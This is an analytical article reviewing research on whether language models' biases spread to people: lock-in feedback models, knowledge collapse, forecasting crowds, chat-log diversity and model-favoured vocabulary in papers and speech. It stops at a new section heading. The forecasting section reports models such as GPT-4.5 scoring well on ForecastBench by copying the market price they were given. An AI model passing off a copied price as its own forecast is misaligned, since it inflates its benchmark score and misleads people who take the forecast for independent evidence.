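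In this theorem, "false" means only that the group never reaches the exact truth, though it may come close. If the 100 people's early measurements have independent errors, their average is typically off by only about a tenth as much as one person's measurement. Lock-in does the most harm when the early errors are shared. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because one misleading report reached everybody, the group could lock in an error more than half as large as one person's.

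Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents discussed four opinions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether falling populations will be good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an authority presented as an expert, which was actually the same model summarising the agents' own views.

Another model placed each agent's view on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, the groups had converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics. One topic was whether people will remember the US Supreme Court judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring sooner. The agents started divided on it, with an average near 0.5, and ended around 0.9.

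The equations do not explain this move to the extremes, because averaging a divided group's views would leave the group near the middle. The cause may be how GPT-4.1 Nano summarises and adopts opinions. Every agent was a copy of this model and shared its biases, and the researchers instructed each agent how much to trust the authority. The simulation shows that such a loop can remove disagreement among copies of one model, but people might respond differently. Qiu and colleagues also looked for a loss of variety in real ChatGPT conversations and found mixed results.

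### Would real groups lock in?

The lock-in result holds only if people and developers are unaware of the loop or ignore it. A developer who knew which users had already consulted the model could give their opinions less weight. This is hard to do well because people seldom say where an opinion came from, but even an imperfect correction would prevent lock-in if it brought the product below 1.

A second requirement is that nothing from outside overrides the group's confidence. People in the model receive new evidence only as a series of equally imperfect private measurements. In reality, evidence can be decisive, as when an election result settles a forecast however sure everyone was. A language model can also gain abilities that do not come from human opinion, for example by learning from computer programs that either work or fail. Qiu and colleagues mention such abilities and fact-checking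 as forces against lock-in, but leave open how strong they are.

The assumption about group size matters most. If the weights stay the same as a group grows, a billion users would need weights of only about 0.00003 for lock-in, which would make it almost certain. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trust usually shrinks in larger groups, so a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. If the AI system gave all its users together the weight of one fully trusted source, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1). The product would then equal λ₂ for a group of any size, and lock-in would happen only if people gave the system's confidence more than full credit.

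These weights also differ from the weight on advice, which is the fraction of the way people move towards the system's answer. A λ₂ of 0.1 means that people count a tenth of the system's stated confidence, so they move further as its confidence grows. Chatbots do not usually state their confidence in a form that people could add up like this, and nobody has measured λ₁ or λ₂ for a real model and its users. The threshold is best read as a description of how lock-in could happen rather than a forecast that it will.

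### Good advice and the incentive to learn

A feedback loop can also weaken collective judgement without passing on any error. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies what happens when advice is so good that people stop learning for themselves. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People who make an effort to learn gain both. Their knowledge of the particular case benefits only them, but what they add to general knowledge helps everyone who comes later.

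A programmer who tracks down a rare fault mainly wants to repair one system, but if they post the solution online, thousands of others can use it. If an AI system repairs the fault instead, the programmer is saved the effort but may not post anything. The paper cites evidence that activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has fallen because people turned to AI tools.

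General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If K is the precision of a community's general knowledge, E is what people's learning adds, and D is the uncertainty that change introduces, then

K(next period) = 1/[D + 1/(K + E)]

With D = 1 and E = 1, K settles at about 0.62. If better AI advice leads people to cut their learning by three quarters, K settles at about 0.39 from that cut alone. People then cut their effort again because, in the model, learning about one's own case is worth less to people with less general knowledge.

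Whether this decline reinforces itself depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If a 1% fall in the benefit of learning reduces effort by less than 4%, general knowledge settles at a lower level but does not disappear. If effort falls by more than 4%, a community that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it, and every community does once the AI's advice is accurate enough. A response that strong may be unusual, particularly in professions such as medicine, where compulsory training keeps effort from falling too far.

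In both cases, and under an extra technical condition, people's welfare rises and then falls as the AI becomes more accurate. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar therefore consider deliberately making personal advice less precise, so that people still have a reason to learn. Better ways of sharing what people discover always improve welfare in the model and make collapse less likely. However, the level of AI accuracy that a community can withstand grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who pool their knowledge.

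The bleakest results depend on the strong assumption that advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge. But a patient who knows no medicine can still benefit from the right prescription. The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is already untrue in mathematics, where AI has helped to solve a famous open problem. In a version of the paper's model where AI generates knowledge of its own, some general knowledge survives even if people stop learning.

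For shared bias, losing people who could notice an error matters more. A doctor who has always followed accurate advice from models may treat patients better than earlier doctors did but be worse at recognising the rare case in which every model gives the same wrong diagnosis. As the models improved, the outside correction that kept the error small in the retraining example would then weaken.

### Forecasts that repeat the market price

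In forecasting, a feedback loop between people and models could run within days. People's trades set the price on a prediction market, AI forecasters have access to the price, and people consult the AI forecasts before they trade again. This improves the price if the AI forecasts add new information, but if they mostly repeat the price, traders may mistake them for independent evidence.

ForecastBench shows how often AI forecasts copy the market price, because it gives many of its competitors that price along with the question. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices and a median difference from them of half a percentage point. On 26 of 122 questions, the forecast matched the price exactly. Copying put GPT-4.5 ahead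 of several newer models on market questions.

*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus, calculates what a forecaster would score on ForecastBench by submitting the price unchanged. The benchmark's organisers had also run their own set of models on the same questions, once with the price and once without it. On the scale below, always forecasting 50% earns 50 points, and perfect forecasts earn 100.

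| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| Benchmark's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price, submitted unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Seeing the price helped these models a lot, but they would have done better by simply repeating it. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the price, came close to demonstrably beating it, and neither did so once Dominus allowed for the number of entries tested.

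A forecaster can score well without adding any information to the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) uses about 371,000 forecasts made between 2024 and 2026 to measure how much better predictions are when they combine a model's forecast with the price than when they use the price alone. On average, adding a model's forecast raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1%. Adding a superforecaster's raised it by about 9%, for example from 50% to 54.5%. Newer models added no more than older ones.

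The figure for superforecasters comes from a single round in 2024, and Vaticinus Research, which published the study, builds forecasting systems itself. The study also compared 17 models with and without access to the price, and all of them moved closer to it when they saw it. The models added almost no information in either condition, so copying had not replaced much independent insight.

Some systems do forecast more accurately than the market price. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes one that had a Brier score of 0.075 on an earlier set of ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.096 for the price alone. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) tested models on markets that predict which words companies will use when they discuss their earnings. Models gave better-calibrated probabilities when the researchers told them to treat the price as a first estimate and evaluate it. Combining the models'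 forecasts with the price also improved accuracy.

As Dominus points out, two good forecasters should often agree, so a forecast close to the market price is not proof of copying. But a system's explanation sometimes shows where its forecast came from. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test of an AI system that forecast US interest-rate decisions. The system did only as well as the market, and it wrote in its explanation for one forecast that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

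An AI forecast that copies the current price cannot by itself push the price away from the truth, because a trader who believes it has no reason to buy or sell. But the price can become less accurate if people who follow the forecast stop contributing what they know. Suppose a price is the average of 100 people's estimates, with independent errors of typical size 20. If 90 of them switch to AI forecasts that repeat the price, the price depends only on the other ten people's estimates, and its typical error rises from 2 points to about 6.

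The price would also adjust more slowly to news. If the 90 forecasts repeated yesterday's price and the other ten people responded to the news at once, the price would close only a tenth of the remaining gap each day. After six days, about half of the gap would remain. Such delays can happen in practice, since the prices ForecastBench supplies are typically ten days old when the forecasts are due. Meanwhile, the AI forecasts would closely match the market, and people could mistake this for evidence that both were right.

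In a real market, the ten informed people could profit from the delay by betting more, which would speed up the correction. Copied forecasts are therefore a greater risk on platforms that simply average their members' forecasts.

AI traders can also make prices more accurate in simulations. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), language models replaced traders who added only random noise, and the price tracked the asset's true value more closely as the models' share of the market grew. This result depends on the models sharing accurate information, and random traders are easy to improve on.

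Evidence is mixed on whether AI traders follow one another. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language models herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. It also describes a simulated market with up to 1,000 AI investors, in which optimism spread until it produced self-fulfilling bubbles. None of the studies in the survey measured herding by AI agents in live markets.

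## Tests for propagation in forecasting crowds

Forecasting platforms are the easiest place to check whether people have started to adopt language models' errors. The platforms keep dated records of the crowd's forecasts, so researchers can compare forecasts made before and after models became available. They can also check the forecasts against what happened, which is rarely possible with political opinions or advice.

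If a crowd's forecast moves towards a model's answer on a single question, that is only weak evidence that the model influenced the crowd, because the answer may have been sensible given what was known at the time. Over hundreds of questions, however, the model's answer and the eventual outcome often lie on opposite sides of the crowd's forecast, and researchers can use those cases to estimate which of the two the crowd tends to move towards.

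### The crowd before and after ChatGPT

Spiro used this approach on 179 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that opened before June 2022 and resolved after June 2023. All of them were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro took the crowd's last forecast before 1 November 2022 and measured three distances from it:

- The crowd's shift is the distance to its first forecast after 1 February 2023.
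- The pull of the outcome is the distance to 1 if the event happened, or to 0 if it did not.
- The pull of the model is the distance to the forecast that language models gave when Spiro later put the same question to them.

The crowd's shift had a correlation of 0.20 with the pull of the model (p = 0.007), so the crowd did tend to move in the models' direction. But people and models could both have been following the evidence. Spiro therefore fitted an equation that includes both pulls:

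shift = −0.015 + 0.061 × (pull of the outcome) + 0.023 × (pull of the model)

If the crowd's forecast starts at 40%, the model's forecast is 70% and the event happens, the equation predicts that the crowd's forecast will rise by just under 3 points. The outcome adds 3.7 points, the model's forecast adds 0.7, and a downward drift that doesn't depend on either subtracts 1.5.

The pull of the outcome was clearly different from zero, but the pull of the model was not (p = 0.36, 95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073). Spiro's conclusion that movement towards the truth "fully explained" the raw correlation is too strong, because the interval is also consistent with a real effect of the model. If a quarter of the forecasters had consulted a model and each had moved a quarter of the way towards its answer, the crowd's average would have moved about 6% of the way, which is inside the interval.

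### How many questions the test needed

Spiro calculates that this test had 23% power, meaning a 23% chance of detecting a true coefficient of 0.023, and estimates that about 500 questions would raise the power to 80%. However, the paper's own standard error implies that the test would need about 1,300.

For 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, an effect must be about 2.49 times its standard error. The standard error was 0.025 with 179 questions, and it shrinks in proportion to the square root of their number. The number of questions needed is therefore

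179 × (2.49 × 0.025/0.023)² ≈ 1,300

| Questions | Power to detect a coefficient of 0.023 | Smallest coefficient detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 179 | 23% | 0.063 |
| 500 | 46% | 0.037 |
| 1,300 | 80% | 0.023 |

A two-sided test, which would also look for movement away from the models, would need nearly 1,700 questions. The number of questions that were open in November 2022 is fixed, so a larger study would have to use other platforms' records from that time or new questions. New questions would have no forecasts from before chatbots were available to compare against.

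### Problems that more questions would not solve

The second reading came only two months after ChatGPT's launch (the paper describes a three-month lag, but counts it from the beginning of November). Many forecasters may not have tried ChatGPT by then. Some of the forecasts in the February figure probably dated from before the launch, because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight but doesn't discard older ones immediately.

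Spiro's test also used three models that no forecaster could have consulted in February 2023, because their developers had not yet released them. If the original ChatGPT would have given different answers, the test would tend to underestimate its influence.

Using later models can also make it look as if models influenced the crowd when they did not. Their training text probably included news from the winter of 2022–23. If that news moved the crowd and also shaped the models' later answers, the crowd would seem to have followed models that did not yet exist. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a review by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), separates two forms of this leakage. A model may receive information from after the date of the supposed forecast, or it may have learned the outcome in training. Allowing for the final outcome, as Spiro did, removes only part of the problem,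 because news can also move a crowd toward the wrong answer.

All three distances also start from the same October forecast, so random error in that forecast can produce a positive correlation even if nobody uses a model. For example, if the crowd had dipped to 40% for a few days and then returned to its usual 45%, that recovery would count as movement towards any model that gave a higher forecast.

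Propagation was unlikely to show up in the crowd's forecast. The crowd was much more accurate than the three models, so its members had little reason to defer to them. Metaculus also reports a median, which a small minority can barely move. Suppose that 100 people's forecasts are spread evenly between 30% and 50%, and ten of them, chosen at random, switch to a model's forecast of 70%. The mean rises by 3 points but the median by only about 1. If the model's forecast had been 95%, the mean would have risen by 5.5 points and the median still by only about 1.

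Spiro also looked for a loss of diversity and found no change in the variance of the crowd's forecasts (p = 0.94). But Spiro measured the variance between questions, using one crowd forecast for each, so it could have stayed the same even if individual forecasters' predictions on every question had become much more alike.

### Errors by subject area

Spiro's third study compared bias fingerprints, the patterns of over- and underestimation across subject areas. If forecasters copied models, their fingerprint should have come to resemble the models' after ChatGPT's launch. The table gives average signed errors for questions that resolved before and after November 2022.

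| Subject | Questions before and after | Models | Crowd before | Crowd after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 and 11 | +0.079 | +0.001 | +0.017 |
| Geopolitics | 90 and 19 | +0.074 | +0.068 | −0.065 |
| Health | 34 and 6 | +0.121 | −0.016 | +0.168 |
| Society | 31 and 15 | +0.167 | +0.133 | +0.027 |
| Technology | 16 and 8 | +0.249 | +0.250 | −0.081 |

The correlation between the crowd's pattern and the models' was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. Spiro infers that the models learned their biases from the same public discussion that had shaped the forecasters' views.

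Inheritance is plausible, but the match before ChatGPT could also be partly luck. If several promising technologies happened to fail, both the crowd and the models would appear to overestimate technology. The paper gives only one set of figures for the models. If those figures cover both periods, about three quarters of the questions they are based on come from before ChatGPT, and shared luck would have raised the earlier correlation more than the later one. The correlation would then have fallen somewhat even if nobody's biases had changed.

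The apparent reversal depends on eight technology questions. Without technology, the correlation calculated from the published figures barely changes, from 0.55 before ChatGPT to 0.41 afterwards. Even with all five subjects, the standard 95% intervals are very wide, from −0.04 to 0.99 before and from −0.93 to 0.80 after.

To test the change, Spiro shuffled the data 10,000 times and reported a p-value of 0.92. The paper does not state whether the test was one-sided. Two correlations, each from five random points, differ by this much about one time in ten, so the 0.92 probably comes from a one-sided test for an increase. In that case, about 8% of the shuffles produced a larger fall. This is weak evidence that the correlation fell and no evidence of convergence.

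The crowd's swing in technology, from +0.250 to −0.081, is about two and a half times what chance would typically produce with so few questions, but it is also the largest of five changes. Spiro suggests that Metaculus forecasters, many of whom know technology well, may have noticed the models' overconfidence and corrected for it. However, the questions in the two periods were different, and a change in the kind of question would explain the swing just as well.

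Inherited bias would also make propagation harder to detect in the before-and-after test. When a crowd and a model start with the same error, consulting the model leaves people's forecasts unchanged, and its only effect would be to make the error last longer. A good test therefore has to measure how quickly people correct their errors, as well as whether their forecasts move towards the model's.

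Prediction markets could supply many more questions for a fingerprint. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) measured how closely prices on Kalshi and Polymarket matched how often events happened, and found that prices on political questions were often too close to 50%. The errors also depended on the time left before the outcome and the size of trades. Researchers comparing two periods would need to hold these factors constant, or they could mistake a change in the mix of questions for a new bias.

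### Experiments that come closest

Several studies have since carried out parts of a better test. The most useful model is *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), in which Rasooly and Rozzi put arbitrary errors into a crowd's forecasts. They used 817 markets on Manifold, where users bet with the platform's own currency and could convert their winnings into donations to charity. They randomly assigned each market to a bet that raised the price by 5 points, a bet that lowered it by 5 points, or no bet.

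The bets carried no information about the events, so an efficient market would have reversed their effect on prices. But the 10-point gap between the raised and lowered prices shrank only to about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

Markets with more traders corrected faster, closing 33% of the gap in a week, compared with 17% in markets with fewer traders. Traders closed 47% of the gap when the same question appeared on Metaculus and 23% when it did not, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.096). An outside estimate may help traders notice an error, but it would be less useful if the forecasters behind it had consulted the same models.

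A price change can last even if traders have not changed their minds. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market of 11 traders who learned nothing from the price. After a change, the price recovered only about 40% of the way, because each trader would risk only a limited amount of money. Researchers testing for propagation must therefore ask traders for their own estimates as well as track the price.

The second reading should come early because unrelated news keeps moving prices. In the experiment, this increased the standard error of the gap between raised and lowered prices from about 0.4 points after a week to 1.4 points after 60 days. Spiro's two readings were at least three months apart.

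Dated forecasts can show whether one forecaster follows another. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) compared Kalshi prices with the National Blend of Models, an American weather forecast that updates every hour. The forecast moved towards the market about four times as far as the market moved towards the forecast. In Chicago, when the forecast changed by 1°F, the market moved by about 0.02°F around the time of publication, apparently because traders already had most of the information. The same method could show whether a crowd moves after a language model changes its forecast, although the crowd may be responding to the same news, which the model received first.

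Other studies varied people's access to AI. Schoenegger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different assistants, but every forecaster had an assistant. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which was meant to show whether people forecast geopolitical events better when they could see statistical models' predictions. Those models projected past figures forward and couldn't produce arguments for their predictions, as a chatbot can.

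Italy's unexpected ban on ChatGPT created a natural experiment. During the ban, financial analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of foreign analysts covering the same firms, according to work by Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and Ni summarised in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026). This suggests that ChatGPT had been making the analysts more accurate. Checking whether their errors diverged during the ban might show whether ChatGPT had also been making those errors more alike.

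None of these studies gave a language model to some people but not others and then measured whether those who had it adopted its errors. *Programming Prescience* (2026), a study of people who build forecasting bots, still describes the challenges of forecasting with AI as "understudied".

### A test that could settle the question

Researchers would first need to record the models' forecasts while the questions are still open. Metaculus' *FutureEval* already does part of this by running the major models on most open questions with a fixed prompt. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared 65 such bots on 327 questions. These forecasts may differ from what ordinary users see, because the prompt includes a news summary and a statement that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. Researchers should therefore also record what popular chatbots answer when somebody asks the question without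 such a prompt.

The models must make their forecasts without access to the crowd's forecast, which many models on ForecastBench are given. A model that copies the market price has no influence of its own on the crowd, and the crowd could appear to agree with it without having learned anything from it.

Next, researchers would randomly assign some participants to use a model and others to answer the same questions on the same days without one. News would reach both groups, so a consistent difference between their forecasts would come from the model. Everyone would forecast once before the first group consulted the model and once after. This would show how far each person moved, and whether people who had started near the truth moved away from it.

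Random assignment greatly reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose a model's forecasts are 10 points too high on average, and people are randomly split into two groups of 50, only one of which has access to the model. If forecasts within a group typically differ from its average by 20 points, the groups' averages on one question would typically differ by 4 points by chance. If everyone with access moves a quarter of the way towards the model, their average rises by 2.5 points, and about 20 questions give 80% power in a two-sided test. If only one in five consults the model, the rise is 0.5 points, and the test needs about 500 questions, or about 50 with 500 people in each group. The number of questions needed in practice would be somewhat higher, because the model's influence would vary between questions.

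Researchers could also copy Rasooly and Rozzi's method by raising the model's forecast by 5 points for some people and lowering it by 5 for others. They could treat any resulting gap between the two groups as error without waiting for the outcomes. They would have to tell participants about the changes afterwards. This version would measure how easily errors spread, while the version with unaltered forecasts would measure the effect of models' actual biases.

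The participants should include people with no forecasting experience, since they have more reason to defer to a model than Metaculus users do. It would be hard to keep the comparison group from using models, because about half of American adults already use chatbots. If some people in the comparison group secretly used one, the two groups would look more alike and the test would underestimate the effect. Supervised sessions would make secret use less likely. Researchers could also offer free access to a random half of the participants and record how much each half used models.

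On public platforms, tests for propagation would have to separate people from bots. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, bots make a large portion of the trades on Manifold, and Alexander describes them competing against people in the Metaculus Cup and trading on Kalshi. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 34 of 39 bot makers surveyed in autumn 2025 used one of the leading models. If bots built on these models join a crowd, its forecast can move towards the models' errors even if no person changes their mind.

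The same problem affects experiments with mixed markets. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) compared how well markets of people, AI traders, or both predicted whether scientific findings would hold up when the studies were repeated. The mixed markets had the lowest error in sociology and political science, and the human markets did best in psychology. But a mixed market's price cannot show whether the people in it adopted the AI traders' views.

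Tracking the same people over several years would show whether their errors converge as they use models more. ForecastBench cannot yet be used this way for superforecasters because, as Good Judgment stresses, its human baseline is a single snapshot from July 2024. A second round with the same superforecasters would allow a comparison, which would be more informative if they reported how they had used AI.

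Finally, the researchers should publish in advance what result would count as propagation. They could estimate the models' average error in each subject from one set of questions, then use a new set to test whether people with access to the models lean in the same direction more than people without it. Using separate sets would prevent the shared luck that may have affected Spiro's fingerprints. They would need to measure accuracy separately, because a group can adopt a model's bias and still forecast better overall.

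They would also have to choose the smallest effect that matters. A reasonable choice is 0.05, which means the group's average moves by half a point for every 10 points of model error, as it would if one person in five moved by a quarter of that error. A confidence interval entirely above 0.05 would show propagation large enough to matter, and one entirely below it would rule that out. Spiro's interval of −0.027 to 0.073 includes 0.05, so it is inconclusive by this standard.

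## Signs of propagation in conversations, language, markets and research

Researchers have less evidence of propagation outside forecasting platforms. Chat logs show what people ask about, word counts show how they write and speak, and trading data show what they buy and sell. If any of these behaviours changes after ChatGPT's release, researchers need to know whether models caused the change and whether it moved people towards the models' errors.

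Good information also makes people agree, so greater agreement alone does not show that an error has spread. Suppose that 60% of people know that microwaves don't make food radioactive, and that after a year of asking chatbots, 95% know it. The chance that two randomly chosen people disagree about this falls from 48% to under 10%. A measure of diversity would show a large loss, even though no error has spread.

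Changes in the topics people choose are the hardest to attribute to models, and changes in the words they use are easier. Attribution is easiest when access to a model suddenly stops, or when people repeat a mistake that hardly anyone would make without a model.

### The topics that scientists study

If models were narrowing research, scientists who use them would concentrate on the questions that models suggest or handle well. But funding, fashion and the supply of data have long led scientists to work on similar questions, so this concentration alone would not show that models were the cause.

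Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI use shrank the range of topics by 4.63%. The papers go back to 1980, and many used AI as a research method, for example to classify images. Such methods work best where data are plentiful, which could draw scientists to the same well-documented topics even if no chatbot suggested them.

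Experiments on generating ideas test chatbots more directly. Sourati and colleagues cite studies in which people who used ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, but the ideas varied less from person to person. Grimmett reports in *AI may be making us think and write more alike* that groups did worse with models than when they combined their own ideas. These were short creative tasks, whereas a research programme lasts years, and its results, arguments and grant reviews might restore the variety or reduce it further. Qiu and colleagues suggest that science could become an echo chamber if both authors and reviewers rely on models, but they present this as a possibility that needs evidence.

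A narrower range of topics also isn't an error in itself. Scientists may have dropped questions that were leading nowhere.

### What people ask ChatGPT about

Qiu and colleagues, who proposed the lock-in model, also looked for signs of a feedback loop in real conversations. They used WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models, recorded over about a year on an independent website. If people and models were reinforcing each other's ideas, users' messages should have become less varied, especially after the site switched to a model trained on newer human data.

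The researchers had a language model list the concepts in each conversation and arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and general ones near the root. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

To measure variety, they considered random pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch of the tree that contained both. If the whole tree has T concepts and the branch has B, the diversity score is

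1 − log(average of T/B)/log T

The score is 1 if every pair of concepts is unrelated and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, it is 0.5 if every pair shares a branch of 1,000 concepts.

The formula is very sensitive to exact repetition. If 0.1% of pairs were identical and the rest were unrelated, the score would be 0.5. If 1% were identical, it would fall to 0.33. A few busy users who kept returning to one subject could therefore lower the score considerably, even if everyone else's messages stayed as varied. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

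The paper's abstract reports "sudden but sustained drops in diversity" after new versions appeared. The main test was for a sudden change in the trend's slope, so diversity need not have dropped on the day of the switch. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches in the data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But at the last GPT-3.5 Turbo switch, none of three alternative measures showed a significant downturn, and one suggested an upturn.

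The results for the whole year also conflict. On moral, political and religious subjects, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across all subjects, diversity fell with both models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have learned to use the models in more ways, which would counteract any narrowing.

A changing mix of users could produce many of these patterns. People who like a new version may use it more while others leave, and users may move some tasks to another model. To account for this, the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for time, language, conversation length and other factors. Version updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the association was statistically significant on only two. On the main measure, the p-value was 0.07.

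Even a real effect of updates would not prove a feedback loop. Any difference between two versions, such as a new tendency to give complete answers that need no follow-up, could change what people type next, even if the new model had learned nothing from users whom the old one had influenced. The messages also show what people talked about rather than what they believed, and two users who both ask about abortion may hold opposite views.

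Qiu and colleagues write that they don't yet know why diversity fell. They propose a browser extension that would alter chatbots' answers for randomly chosen users. Such an experiment could separate the effect of the answers from changes in who was asking.

### Model-favoured words in scientific papers

Words are easier to trace than topics because models recognisably overuse certain ones, such as "delve" and "meticulous". Research cited in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) links this overuse to training on human feedback rather than to the models' basic design or original training text. If people use models to write, these words should become more common in their work, but that would also happen if the words were already coming into fashion.

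Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) give the highest estimate for science in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. They analysed 1,194,287 open-access papers from 2017 to 2025 and tracked 379 words that models favour. They extended each word's 2018 to 2022 trend to estimate how many papers would have contained it without language models.

In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with a projected 33%. That leaves 67% of abstracts that would not have contained it, and something added it to the equivalent of 17 of those 67 points. Even if models put "these" into every abstract they edited, they must have edited at least 17/67 of them, or about 25%. In general, if p is the projected share and q the actual one, the minimum is

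(q − p)/(1 − p)

Searching for any of a large set of rarer words gives a higher minimum estimate, because an edited paper is very likely to contain at least one of them. For whole papers, the minimum was 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, and 89% in December 2025 alone.

The 89% includes any paper in which a model helped with at least some of the text. For December 2025, models were estimated to have helped with 68% of 255-word passages in Discussion sections and 32% in Methods sections. Authors interpret their results in the Discussion, so a model's slant would matter more there than in a description of laboratory equipment. But many authors may only have wanted better English. Estimated use in 2025 was 37% in countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% elsewhere.

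These figures assume that the old trends would have continued. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) notes that excess words show only a departure from the earlier trend, and that attributing it to models requires further assumptions. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that people may have adopted the words in their own writing, or may now avoid them. They consider both effects smaller than that of direct editing, and surveys in which most researchers report using models support this view.

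Some of these words have already become less common. According to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026), the share of abstracts from the publisher MDPI that contained "crucial" rose from 3.5% in 2022 to 9.9% in 2024, then fell to 7.9% in 2025. Use of models was still rising, so the likely causes are that newer models tend to use different words and that authors delete words that might reveal they used a model.

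The studies show how widely language models are used in scientific writing, but not whether authors' judgement has changed, since a model can insert "underscore" into a paper whose author would never say it.

### The same words in speech

Unscripted speech is a better test than writing of whether people have absorbed a model's habits, because speakers cannot paste in a chatbot's words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this with podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, and have since extended their data to April 2026. They transcribed episodes and used software to select 824,634 that sounded like spontaneous conversation, totalling 737,083 hours.

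For each word that ChatGPT favours, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of words that ChatGPT does not favour. They chose the mixture so that its frequency closely matched the favoured word's before ChatGPT's release. If the two frequencies diverge after the release, ChatGPT is a plausible cause.

Use of "delve" rose to about 44% above its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts between 13 and 18 months after the release, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. It rose by about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the result for education was not quite statistically significant. It was 9% above its control in a sample from all kinds of podcast, and 7% below its control in sports podcasts.

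Spoken use of "delve" then fell. In the last six months of data, it was 15% below its control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the general sample. By then, press coverage had made the word a well-known sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models no longer overused it.

The finding extends beyond one word. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly, while 8 became less common, 2 of them clearly. "Underscore" was one of the two that clearly declined, yet *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that the share of biomedical research papers containing the word rose from 3.2% in 2022 to 29.9% in 2025. A word can therefore spread through papers without becoming more common in conversation.

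The main rival explanation is that models learned to favour words that were already becoming popular. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), a smaller study of unscripted speech, found a weaker effect than in writing. It had no measure of what would have happened without models, so it concluded that they might only be amplifying an existing trend. Yakura and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating their analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared on each of 28 earlier dates. The favoured words showed no average rise after those dates.

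They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two randomly assigned names for each object, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. Because the names were randomly assigned, people's existing preferences can't explain the difference. The experiment took a single session, so it does not show how long the habit lasts.

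### Why a word is not a belief

The podcasts and the experiment are good evidence that chatbots change how people speak, but they reveal little about what people believe. "Delve" is neither true nor false, and someone can pick up "crucial" from a chatbot and use it to argue against the chatbot's advice. Calling a cup a mug also has no real consequences, whereas a person deciding whether a treatment is safe has more reason to resist a suggestion and may have other evidence. Someone can also adopt a model's estimate of a 70% chance of recession without picking up any of its vocabulary.

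Sourati and colleagues make the broadest case that the effects go beyond vocabulary, arguing that models are standardising language, perspectives and ways of reasoning. Their article is an opinion piece that draws on other people's studies, which support some parts of the claim better than others.

The evidence on language is the most extensive. When models polish posts, essays or news articles, the texts become more alike in complexity, and it becomes harder to infer the writer's age, personality or political affiliation. In an earlier version, Sourati and colleagues also report that style is becoming less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing. Their evidence on perspectives comes largely from experiments with deliberately slanted writing assistants, and much of their evidence on reasoning concerns how models reason rather than how users do. They list the long-term effects on users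 as an open question because nobody has followed people's thinking over several years.

They also accept that variety has drawbacks, since people who share a standard language can coordinate more easily. A group can therefore benefit from writing alike even when making similar errors would harm it.

### Markets when ChatGPT is unavailable

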